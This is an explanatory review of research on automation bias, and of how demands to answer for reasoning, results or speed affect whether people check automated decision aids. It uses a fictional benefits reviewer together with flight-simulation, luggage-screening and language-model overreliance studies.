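# Process, outcome and speed accountability in checking automated decision aids

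## What automated aids get wrong and what people can be held accountable for

An automated decision aid is a system that alerts a person to a problem or recommends a decision, but leaves the decision to that person. Examples include cockpit warnings and AI models that rank job applicants for recruiters. People who use these aids often accept the advice without checking it against anything else, and so make mistakes when the advice is wrong. One remedy is accountability, which means telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions. A manager may ask them how they reasoned, whether the decision turned out right, or how long it took, and there is no reason to expect these demands to have the same effect on how carefully people check. Experiments on accountability go back to the early 1970s, but few compare these demands on people using an automated aid, so much of the case for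 any one demand is inferred from research on human judgment in general.

### A recommendation and a file

For example, a reviewer in a public benefits office receives claims all day. For each one, her screen shows an AI model's recommendation to pay or refuse, with a one-line explanation. She can open the claimant's file, which contains the application form, payslips and letters, with one click. She makes the decision and signs it.

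Suppose the aid recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much, but the earnings come from a job he lost in March, and the file contains a letter from his former employer confirming this. If the reviewer refuses the claim, she makes a commission error, which means following wrong advice from the aid although other available information contradicts it. In another claim, two documents give different addresses for the claimant. The aid normally flags such mismatches but has missed this one. If the reviewer pays the claim because she saw no flag, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it.

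Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied a task similar to the fictional reviewer's job. Participants selected job applicants using an AI-based dashboard that made recommendations, and they could look into the applicants' data before deciding.

Both of the reviewer's errors come from automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Kupfer and colleagues list aviation, medicine, the military, process control and quality control among the fields where researchers have found it. Automation bias does not always lead to an error. If the reviewer accepts forty recommendations unread and the aid is right every time, she has made no mistake but has checked nothing. A decision can also be wrong without automation bias. If the employer's letter had never reached the file, a reviewer who read every page would still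 have refused the claim. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to whether people are checking. The important behavior is verification, which means comparing the aid's output, or its silence, with information that does not come from the aid. Opening the file does not guarantee a right decision, because people sometimes look at the information they need and still follow the wrong advice.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing. Kupfer and colleagues argue that a human overseer has to assess the recommendation actively and that passive approval is not enough, although a human signature under each refusal seems to satisfy the article.

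### Why people accept the advice

Researchers usually give three explanations of automation bias. The first is that people follow a recommendation because it takes less effort than finding and weighing information themselves, especially under time pressure. The second is that people believe the aid is better at the job than they are. Someone who does not know how often a system fails can easily overrate it. Consistent with this, Kupfer and colleagues found that participants checked more when told about possible system errors. The third is shared responsibility. People tend to put in less effort when others share a task, and a person working with a machine may treat it as a colleague and assume that it has already examined the information.

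All of these explanations may apply to the same reviewer at once, but they lead to different expectations about accountability. If she is only saving effort, nearly any demand that penalizes carelessness ought to help. If she thinks the aid is the better judge, a demand to be right could make her rely on it more, because agreeing with it looks like the best way to be right. If she feels that the machine carries half the responsibility, she needs a clear sense that she alone will have to answer for the decision. Adding a second person may not give her that sense. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone.

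### Accountability, responsibility and pay

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain or justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015) divide this expectation into parts in *An accountability account*, a review of research on accountability at work. The person thinks that someone may evaluate her decision and that she might have to explain it. The audience matters to her, and she expects rewards or sanctions to depend on its verdict. Hall and colleagues treat all this as a state of mind, which can exist even if no evaluation ever happens. Reviewers may be responsible under the office manual for every decision they sign, but if none of them ever expects to explain one, the rule will probably change very little.

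Responsibility is a duty to do a task, whether or not anyone is watching. The reviewer is responsible for a claim from the moment it enters her queue. She is accountable for it once she expects a supervisor or an appeal tribunal to ask her about it. Some researchers use the two words interchangeably, while others, as Hall and colleagues report, reserve accountability for cases with an external audience. The distinction is worth keeping because when Kupfer and colleagues told one group of participants that they were responsible for the decision, the group did not check more, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that people reminded of a duty, unlike people expecting an interview, have no one to prepare for.

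Incentive pay differs from accountability because a bonus for correct decisions rewards a result without requiring an explanation. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that in several experiments the participants who were supposedly accountable for outcomes never faced an interviewer and only received money for good results. Any effect in those experiments may therefore be due to the money. *The social context of accountability*, a Virginia Tech thesis on performance ratings, separated the two by leading some raters to expect feedback on how they justified their ratings and others to expect a reward.

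People can also earn a bonus without doing the job any better. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced the rise by shifting shipment dates and prepaying for services, at a cost to the firm. Tetlock and Mellers present this as a failure of outcome accountability, though in their account the pressure came from the bonus. They imagine managers of intelligence analysts similarly inflating their accuracy scores by taking responsibility for more things that are easy to predict. A benefits reviewer on an accuracy bonus could do the same by picking the simplest claims from the queue.

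### The question she expects afterwards

Tetlock and Mellers describe accountability in terms of who must answer to whom for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. The "for what" is the accountability target. The easiest way to tell targets apart is to imagine the conversation the reviewer expects to have after she signs.

Under process accountability, a person expects someone to ask "How did you reach this decision?" and must answer for how she decided, whatever the result. Under outcome accountability, she expects the question "Was the decision right?" and must answer for the result, however she reached it. Under speed accountability, she expects the question "How many claims did you close today?" and must answer for how quickly she decides. Speed is also a result in a loose sense, but it needs its own name because she can meet a speed target even if all her decisions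 are wrong.

Patil and colleagues define pure process accountability as giving minimal regard to the accuracy of results, and pure outcome accountability as giving minimal regard to the methods behind them. If the reviewer reads a file carefully but a skilfully forged payslip deceives her, she can explain her reasoning even though the decision is wrong. If she accepts a recommendation without reading the file and it happens to be correct, she meets the outcome standard but can say only that she agreed with the recommendation. A speed target favours the second case because she saves the time needed to read the file.

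According to Patil and colleagues, defenders of process accountability think it is unfair to blame people for results they could not control. Defenders of outcome accountability reply that employees can follow an approved procedure to the letter and then use it as an excuse. Both sides have a point about the benefits office, where the reviewer cannot prevent every forgery but could also learn to write "file reviewed" under claims whose files she has barely looked at.

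Most accountability systems, according to Patil and colleagues, are hybrids that emphasize either process or outcome, with the balance changing by task. Tetlock and Mellers give an example from finance, where some firms let traders profit from being right, but only within risk limits, and a trader who makes a great deal of money by breaking those limits can lose the job. They read a 2007 directive for American intelligence analysts as emphasizing process. Most of its standards concern good reasoning, such as describing the reliability of sources, separating assumptions from evidence and considering alternatives, although the last one requires judgments to be as accurate as the available information allows. Tetlock and Mellers also ask how an agency should balance timeliness against accuracy when some cases demand rapid action and others leave time to think.

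Our reviewer might face all three targets in one week. A supervisor reads a sample of her written reasons, head office tracks how many of her decisions fail on appeal, and a counter on the wall shows the number of claims closed since nine o'clock. The targets may officially carry equal weight, but the counter changes every few minutes and an appeal can take months, so the counter may well influence her most. If reviewers check more after such an office reforms its rules, researchers can't tell which target caused the increase, so experiments that vary one target at a time are especially valuable.

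### When accountability improves judgment

Making people accountable does not reliably make them think better. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on social judgments and choices to find out when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. According to Hall and colleagues' summary of the review, accountability typically improves judgment when people learn of it before they decide and do not know which answer their audience prefers.

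Both conditions matter. A reviewer who cannot guess what her questioner wants to hear has no safe answer ready, so to avoid looking foolish she thinks of the objections a sensible critic might raise and looks at the evidence with those in mind. Psychologists call this preemptive self-criticism. It can only change a decision she has yet to make. If she hears about the interview after signing the refusal, she is likely to look for reasons why the refusal was right. Knowing the questioner's preference, meanwhile, encourages her to conform to it. In the experiment reported in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), people who knew their audience's views and had not yet committed themselves moved towards those views.

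Beck (2017) interviewed Tetlock about this work in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*. Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." For accountability to help, he added, people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before. Beck also cited a finding from Tetlock's earlier review that people who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their own views more strongly or disengage from the task. Reviewers who think an audit exists only to catch them out might react the same way.

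In a later and more encouraging review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) found that accountability had numerous desirable effects on decisions and behaviour. The review's supplement lists 211 studies with 266 experiments, from a search that ran to 2016. The two conclusions may differ less than they seem to, because laboratory studies have tended to examine favourable forms of accountability, in which nobody tells the participants what a good procedure looks like. Aleksovska and colleagues also caution that behavioural findings do not always translate to public administration, which includes the benefits office.

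An automated aid makes it harder to meet Lerner and Tetlock's second condition, that the reviewer not know which answer her audience prefers. Her employer chose the aid, and she sees its recommendation before she reads the file, so she could reasonably take it for the answer the office wants. Managers can weaken that impression by telling reviewers that they expect disagreement with the aid, and they can announce in advance that reviewers will be questioned. They still have to decide whether to ask about her reasoning, her accuracy or her speed, and that choice may affect whether she opens the file and reads it.

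## How a person checks an aid, and how researchers measure it

Checking takes several steps. When the aid recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much, the benefits reviewer first has to decide whether to look further. If she does, she has to find a cue that doesn't come from the aid, such as the former employer's letter, and compare it with the recommendation. If the two conflict, she has to decide which to believe, and if she believes the letter, she has to pay the claim. A failure at any of these steps leads to the same wrong refusal, so her manager can't tell from the refusal which step failed.

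### Where a check fails

The cue has to be independent of the aid, which can be hard to judge when an office's systems are connected. The one-line explanation on the reviewer's screen is part of the aid's output, so reading it closely is not verification. A summary page doesn't help either if it takes its earnings figure from the same database as the aid. If that database still lists the job the claimant lost in March, the page will match the recommendation even though both are wrong.

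Omission errors usually start when the reviewer doesn't look at the file. In the claim with two different addresses, no flag appears, so she has no on-screen reason to open it and would do so only out of habit. Even if she opens it, she can read both documents and miss the difference because she doesn't compare the addresses.

With a commission error, the recommendation gives her an occasion to check, but more can go wrong afterwards. She may leave the file closed, read only the application form, or read the letter without taking in the date. She may understand the letter but decide that the aid must have information she lacks. She may even be sure the aid is wrong and still refuse the claim, because overruling the aid means filling in a form. More time for each file would help in some of these cases, but not if she has read the letter and still believes the recommendation.

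### The flight task

In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran an experiment in which people could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) covered the published paper. The researchers later studied accountability with a similar task. The fullest description is in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies.

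Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of eight minutes and twenty seconds. They used a joystick throughout to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and four gauges, and press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students worked from the map and gauges alone. The other half also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel on the same screen that announced events and showed which button to press.

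The aid did not announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive for another six. The experimenters had warned the students that it could fail in both ways and told them that the map and gauges were always accurate. A student who checked the relevant map or gauge could therefore find the right answer without having to work out which source to trust.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka counted a miss only when a student pressed nothing, so a wrong button still counted as noticing. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves about 59%. Both groups had the same gauges and joystick, so general inattention can't explain the difference.

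Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six. The other group has no equivalent figure because it had no directives to follow.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students who worked alone. They were ahead by about 11 on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, so they must have been behind by about six on the other 12. Their higher total accuracy is a good reason to keep the aid. But the aid itself was right on 88 events, so students supervising it did about as well as if they had simply obeyed it.

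On average, the students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. This is evidence against the idea that people follow an aid because they overrate it. Shared responsibility fits the results better. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, as did students who thought that it made them more accurate, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. However, they answered these questions after flying, so some may have been rationalizing their own inattention.

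### Telling people to verify

Skitka then tried some obvious remedies. In her second study, 144 students did a shorter version of the task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls while the co-pilot helped watch the screen and did multiplication problems. Some crews learned in training that they could verify the aid's directives against the map and gauges, and others learned that they had to. A third group also heard about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of all crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

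None of these remedies changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Crews followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives, and only the training affected this number. Crews told that they could verify followed an average of 3.84, those told that they must verify followed 3.31, and those taught about the errors followed 2.59. Skitka found no reliable improvement from ordering crews to verify, prompting them on the screen or adding a second person. Each combination of remedies had only eight crews, so she could easily have missed a small effect.

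The prompt's failure is not very surprising. It appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it couldn't help students decide which ones to check, and they faced no interview where they would have to explain ignoring it. Learning about the errors gave them an idea of what to look for. It makes sense that this helped only with commission errors, because a directive shows when to check. To avoid omission errors, students had to keep scanning the gauges while nothing seemed to be happening.

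Studies of language models show a similar pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no warning. In another study, people who read a description of where an AI system tends to fail became better at detecting its errors in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence for such descriptions promising but limited.

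### Not looking or not believing

Students who followed a wrong directive in the flight task may never have looked at the gauge, or they may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Nobody recorded where they looked. Skitka addressed this indirectly with three studies in which students read about a conflict and chose what to do, which ensured that they saw the evidence.

In one of these, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner. After a loud bang, the computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in how often the computer and the gauges were right (50, 80 or 90% of the time) and whether an airport was near or far away. Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student sided with the computer and −1 if with the gauges. The average was 0.01. When one source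 was more reliable, most students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges.

The average was −0.01 among 69 students given a version about a car with engine trouble, and 0.04 among 61 given one about a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people do not discount other evidence just because an aid contradicts it. She argued that people in the flight task had mostly failed to look at the other evidence.

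This is an argument by elimination, and the scenarios made weighing the evidence unusually easy because the students knew exactly how reliable each source was. A benefits reviewer has no reliability figure for letters from former employers. The averages also hide a split in the airliner study, where individual scores formed two clusters, at about −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

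The car and reactor studies suggest that people may also follow wrong directives because they prefer acting to doing nothing. In each, one source called for action and the other for none, and students tended to favour whichever called for action. In the reactor study the average was +0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one. In the car study the preference appeared only when it was safe to stop. The directives in the flight task generally called for pressing a button, so some of the 3.92 errors may reflect a preference for acting rather than particular trust in the aid.

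More direct evidence comes from experiments that record which information people open. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an aid displays a diagnosis, which the operator can check against the system's readings. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four specific readings to confirm, so researchers can tell from the log whether the operator opened all the necessary readings or only some of them.

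In earlier experiments with this system, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not checked it properly, and only a minority of participants who had looked at all the necessary readings made the error. Participants were also more likely to accept diagnoses without checking them if the aid had never failed during their training. These results support Skitka's conclusion.

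Failure to look at the readings doesn't account for every commission error, however. From their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that people can also make these errors when they see contradictory readings and discount them, or look at the readings without taking them in. They describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. Some followed wrong advice even though the movement of the aircraft contradicted it. Those pilots could feel the conflicting evidence without searching for it, so a failure to look can't explain their mistake.

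### When a check is worth the time

If people often fail at the decision to look, it helps to ask when looking would be worth it to them. The inequality below is only an illustration and comes from none of these experiments. The reviewer checks a recommendation when

q × d × L + b > c

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the aid is wrong | 0.06 |
| d | Chance that the check reveals the error, if there is one | 0.9 |
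| L | Loss the reviewer bears for an uncaught error | 30 minutes of work |
| b | Credit she receives for a recorded check | 0 |
| c | Cost of checking | 2 minutes |

The value of q roughly matches the share of wrong directives in the flight task, and the other values are invented. The expected benefit of checking is 0.06 × 0.9 × 30, or 1.62 minutes. This is less than the two minutes the check takes, so she doesn't check. Even a check that revealed every error would save her only 1.8 minutes on average. She would start checking if an uncaught error lost her more than about 37 minutes, or if the check took less than 1.62 minutes.

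L is her own loss, which may be far smaller than the claimant's. A wrong refusal can leave him unable to pay his rent, but in this example she only spends half an hour redoing the work. Accountability can make her feel more of the consequences.

Outcome accountability raises L, because she has to answer for the wrong refusal. The size of the increase depends on how likely someone is to discover the error and trace it to her. If only one wrong refusal in three is discovered, a penalty equivalent to 90 minutes counts as 30 minutes when she decides whether to open the file.

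Speed accountability raises c. If the counter on the wall makes each minute in a file feel like two, a two-minute check feels like four, and she will do it only if missing an error would be worse for her than losing 74 minutes.

Process accountability mainly raises b, because she gets credit for being able to show how she decided. A credit worth half a minute brings the left side to 2.12, enough to make her check. Process accountability may also raise d, if she reads the letter more carefully because she expects someone to ask what she compared with what. But b does not depend on d. If ticking a box earns the credit, so does a token check, an act that leaves a record of checking but is unlikely to reveal an error. A token check also takes much less time.

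No target changes the aid's real failure rate, but the reviewer can only act on her own estimate of it. In the flight task, the students thought that the aid failed to announce nearly one event in five. With q at 0.18 and the other values unchanged, a check would be worth almost five minutes, so they should have checked constantly. They didn't, and one likely reason is that L was close to zero for students flying an imaginary aircraft for course credit. They also gave their estimates at the end, after they had seen the aid fail.

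The inequality works less well for omission errors, because there is no single recommendation to check. A gauge in the flight task returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so a student would have had to look about 400 times during the session to be certain of catching every gauge event. The aid failed to announce only four of those events, so each look had about a 1% chance of revealing one it had missed. A look takes little effort, but it takes attention away from the joystick.

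The evidence on how the effort of checking affects automation bias is mixed. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed research from healthcare and other fields and found the bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify, contrary to the prevailing view that it comes from doing several tasks at once. However, the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* varied the complexity of the prescribing task and interrupted some participants, and neither affected the number of errors. Participants could open a drug reference with one click, so looking something up may not have taken much more effort for a harder prescription.

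### Errors, clicks and minutes

Most of the figures so far are error rates. These are easy to collect, and employers ultimately want to prevent errors, but researchers can count them only when the aid is wrong. Researchers also need a comparison with people who have no aid. Without the unaided students' 0.18 misses, the 2.44 misses in the flight task could just mean that the gauges were hard to watch. Lyell and Coiera found few studies that reported a statistical test of automation bias against a control condition.

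Counting the sources that people open measures verification more directly. Researchers can do this on every trial, including those where the aid is right, but they have to know which sources matter, as they do in the life-support simulation, or they will count opening irrelevant ones as verification. People can also open a document without reading it.

Time spent on the evidence helps to distinguish people who read it from people who only click on it, but someone who spends four minutes on a payslip may be careful, confused or distracted. Time and clicks can also move in opposite directions, as they did on one level of the dashboard that Kupfer and colleagues used. The safest approach is to record both, along with the final decision.

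In studies of language models, most researchers record much less than this. Blanchard and colleagues separate skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking) from verification and from reliance, which is whether the answer affects the person's decision. They also distinguish an attempt to verify from a successful one. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. Even these counts overstate how much researchers measure, because they often design an intervention to make people check and then measure only whether people followed the advice. If fewer people follow wrong advice after such an intervention, they may have checked more, or they may have become more suspicious of all advice.

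Researchers don't all measure reliance the same way either, as Raees and Papangelis found in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments. The general idea is that people should accept an AI system's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. By that standard, a person who rejects a bad recommendation on a hunch does as well as one who rejects it after reading the file.

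A few researchers have started to log what people do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 participants a quiz, an article to summarize and a trip to plan. The researchers had planted errors in the answers of the language model that participants used. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting, pauses and switches to other windows, and the researchers looked for patterns associated with leaving the errors in the final answer.

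People who left fewer errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit text after pasting it. Those who left more tended to skip that reading, copy whole sections and keep going back to the model's answers. Some had doubts, asked the model a follow-up question and accepted the error anyway. Asking the same model again is not verification, because the second answer comes from the same source, so researchers who simply count messages would mistake these questions for checking. The closest thing to verification in these logs is a switch to another window, but the logs don't show whether the person checked anything there.

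Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, which was wrong half of the time. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Eighty-two participants consulted sources other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to search. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether participants searched, which suggests that they could not tell which answers needed checking.

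Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers either. But the researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, and they took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so web searches may still be useful for other questions. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a whole genus. A participant who searched could easily find the same mistake, so d in the inequality was low. Visiting other AI tools did predict accuracy overall, but the relationship was not statistically significant on the questions the chatbot got wrong, where a check could reveal an error.

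The proportion of people who never check may be higher outside this experiment. Yazan and colleagues removed participants who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, reasonably assuming they were not trying. But a reviewer who accepts forty recommendations without reading them behaves in much the same way. The remaining participants had a web search button on every page. They had also installed the extension themselves and knew that the researchers would see which pages they opened, which may have encouraged some of them to check.

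## Being answerable for speed or for one part of the job

People who know that someone will examine their work may check an aid more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) describes an experiment on whether social accountability reduces omission and commission errors. According to the abstract, participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The abstract doesn't give error rates or the size of the reduction, and it reports no results for people accountable for something narrower, such as response time or a single task.

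In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, the one just described and Shah and Bliss (2017), and reports that accountability reduced errors in both. He also points out that in earlier research the experimenter was present and posed as an authority figure, so some participants may have been careful because someone important was nearby. A benefits reviewer who works alone would feel less of that pressure.

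The two targets in the abstract, overall performance and accuracy, are both results, so being answerable for them is not process accountability. A participant could do well on either without being able to explain a single decision. The researchers still seem to have expected accountability to change how people think. Wilkins quotes their description of it as a pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complex ways. On their earlier flight task, a demand for accuracy was close to a demand for checking, because the map and gauges were always right and always on the screen. But a reviewer in a benefits office can check and still be wrong, because letters go missing and people forge payslips.

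Two abstracts come closer to process accountability. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that students who felt accountable for their strategies for dealing with the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors, as did professional pilots. But they compared people who reported this feeling with people who didn't, so the checking could have produced the feeling. A student who has checked the gauges all session may well say she felt accountable for her strategy. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, describe a similar result from two groups in a simulated cockpit, but those participants felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. If both abstracts describe the same data, which seems likely, the participants' answers probably didn't separate process from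 outcome very well.

Making a student answer for her overall performance could help because she doesn't know which part of the job the interviewer will ask about, so she can't safely neglect any part. If she has to answer only for her speed, or only for how well she handles the joystick, she knows she can neglect the rest.

### Attention goes to the scored task

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. They explained both in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task is easy to neglect because the aid keeps running whether or not anyone is watching it.

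Suppose an experimenter tells a student in the flight task that she will have to explain only her tracking score afterwards. The target she is following never stops moving, so each glance at a gauge risks letting it drift and lowering her score. Missing a gauge event does not affect the score. It is then sensible for her to leave the gauges to the aid, even if she knows that it sometimes fails.

In Skitka's first study, the students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than the students without it, but the two groups' tracking scores and ratings of their own effort did not differ detectably. The three questions about effort were about whether the students had tried to improve their tracking and to respond faster to waypoints and gauges, and none was about checking. An examiner with only the tracking scores and effort ratings would have had no reason to think that one group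 was watching the gauges and the other wasn't.

The same result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the attentional account. If the aid had freed attention and the students had used it on the joystick, their tracking should have improved. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough attention to help. But none of these students had to answer for tracking in particular, so they had no special reason to give it their spare attention.

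In the crew study, Skitka gave each co-pilot a scored task of 75 multiplication problems, to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and asked them to solve as many as they could accurately. This may help explain why adding a co-pilot did not reduce errors, since co-pilots may have favored the multiplication because finished problems are easier to count than glances at a gauge. Shared responsibility would explain the result equally well.

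Wilkins argues for holding an operator accountable for one part of a complex system. Such a system can have too many parts for one person to follow, so it may help to direct the operator's effort to the part that needs it most. His example is an unmanned aircraft, whose operator might be accountable for navigation, reconnaissance or flight control. This makes sense if the designers know where the automation is likely to fail. If they guess wrong, they will draw the operator's attention away from the failure. Wilkins did not test the idea and describes it as a gap in the research.

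### The fastest answer on the screen

A speed target encourages reviewers to accept the aid's recommendation, because it is already on the screen when they open a claim. The temptation is greatest with the longest files, which are often the complicated claims.

In the earlier example, the benefit of a check to the reviewer was equivalent to 1.62 minutes, less than the 2 minutes it took. If speed pressure makes those 2 minutes count as 4, the benefit falls 2.38 minutes short. The half-minute credit for a recorded check, which was enough to justify checking before, is now far too small. The aid's error rate above which checking is worthwhile also rises, from about 7% of claims to about 15%.

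Hurrying may also make the check worse. If she skims the employer's letter and her chance of noticing an error falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the check is worth only 1.08 minutes. The two effects reinforce each other, since a quick look is less likely to find an error and so gives her less reason to check next time.

The next table compares two ways she could spend an eight-hour day. She needs 4 minutes per claim if she accepts the recommendation unread and 6 minutes if she checks it. These times are invented. As before, the aid is wrong on 6% of claims.

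| | Accepts every recommendation | Checks every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims closed | 120 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Wrong decisions she signs | 7.2 | 0.48 |

The counter on the wall shows only the first row, where accepting everything looks 50% better. The reviewer who accepts everything signs fifteen times as many wrong decisions, but each one adds to her count just as a right decision does. The supervisor might even ask the slower reviewers to learn from her.

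Speed pressure can also discourage people from acting on what they find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. For the benefits reviewer, the extra effort is filling in a form to overrule the aid. If the form takes five minutes, catching an error saves her 25 minutes instead of 30, and the value of a check falls from 1.62 minutes to 1.35. If speed pressure also makes each minute spent on the form count double, the value falls to 1.08. An office could remove this part of the problem by making the aid's advice as quick to refuse as to accept.

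### What happens when people hurry

Some experiments hurry people by telling them to respond quickly or by limiting their time. These experiments show what people give up when they have less time, but being hurried isn't the same as being accountable for speed, because a participant with a time limit may not expect to explain a slow answer to anyone.

Without an aid, people who are asked to work fast give up accuracy. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* reports an experiment in which participants did an easy and a hard version of the same task. When the instructions emphasized accuracy, participants were right 95% of the time on the easy version and 86% on the hard one. When the instructions emphasized speed, accuracy fell to 85% and 75%, which means the error rate on the easy version tripled.

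*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* comes closer to the reviewer's situation. Participants searched for target objects with and without an automated aid. Those under low time pressure were right 90.4% of the time and those under high time pressure 83.7%. Most of the difference came from missed targets. Accuracy was 9.4 points lower under high pressure when a target was present and 4.0 points lower when there was none. The aid did not improve overall accuracy, which averaged 86.3% with it and 88.3% without it. Missing a target is the same kind of failure as missing a mismatch between two addresses, so these results support the idea that hurried people make worse checks. They are weaker evidence about whether hurried people skip checks, because luggage screeners have to look at the image anyway.

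In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), participants made an initial judgment on their own and a final one with help from a simulated facial recognition system. Greater time pressure made them rely on the system more. The researchers had also predicted that it would make them accept more of the system's errors, but this effect was not statistically significant. When the system was wrong, participants' final judgments were less accurate than their initial ones, with a relative drop of 31.1% under low time pressure, 45.3% under medium and 44.4% under high.

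As the researchers note, these percentages look consistent with the prediction, at least from low to medium pressure. They wanted the system to be about as accurate as modern ones, so it made only two errors in each condition, which gave participants few chances to catch one. The null result is therefore weak evidence that hurrying is safe. But participants had already examined the faces when they changed their minds. They had the independent information and gave it up, so the drop reflects a failure to believe the evidence more than a failure to look for it. A speed target in a benefits office would mainly cause staff not to look for the evidence.

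Other studies of time pressure and automation bias have had conflicting results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, reviews this research and suggests that the effect may depend on the task or setting. This would make sense if the time needed for checking matters. A pathologist with the tissue image in front of her can compare it with the AI's suggestion in seconds, so a deadline hardly limits her ability to check. If she has to request another stain or find an old report, the same deadline could make checking impossible.

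Researchers may also have created speed pressure without meaning to. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowdwork site, where workers try to finish many tasks as fast as possible. These participants had no stake in their tasks and no knowledge of them; one task, for example, was judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. The survey attributes the bias to many participants having no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

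If that is right, some of the best-known evidence of automation bias partly reflects what happens when people earn more by working faster. But the comparison can't confirm this, because the experts also knew more about the task and cared more about the answer. A better test would pay some crowdworkers by the hour and others from the same pool by the task.

### Why the unmeasured task loses effort

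The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this problem in general terms in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). They considered a worker who has more than one task, some of which her employer can measure better than others. Suppose the employer starts to pay for the task it can measure. If both tasks draw on the same limited effort, each hour she spends on the unmeasured task now costs her the pay she could have earned on the other. She moves effort towards the measured task, and the stronger the reward, the more she moves. An employer who cares about both tasks may therefore do better with a weak reward or a flat salary than with a strong reward for the task it can measure.

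For the benefits reviewer, closing claims is the measured task and checking is the unmeasured one. She may think checking is worthwhile and do some of it while her pay is the same either way. If she is then rewarded for closing claims, each check takes time she could use to earn the reward. She may therefore check less, even if she is neither lazy nor dishonest and her opinion of checking stays the same.

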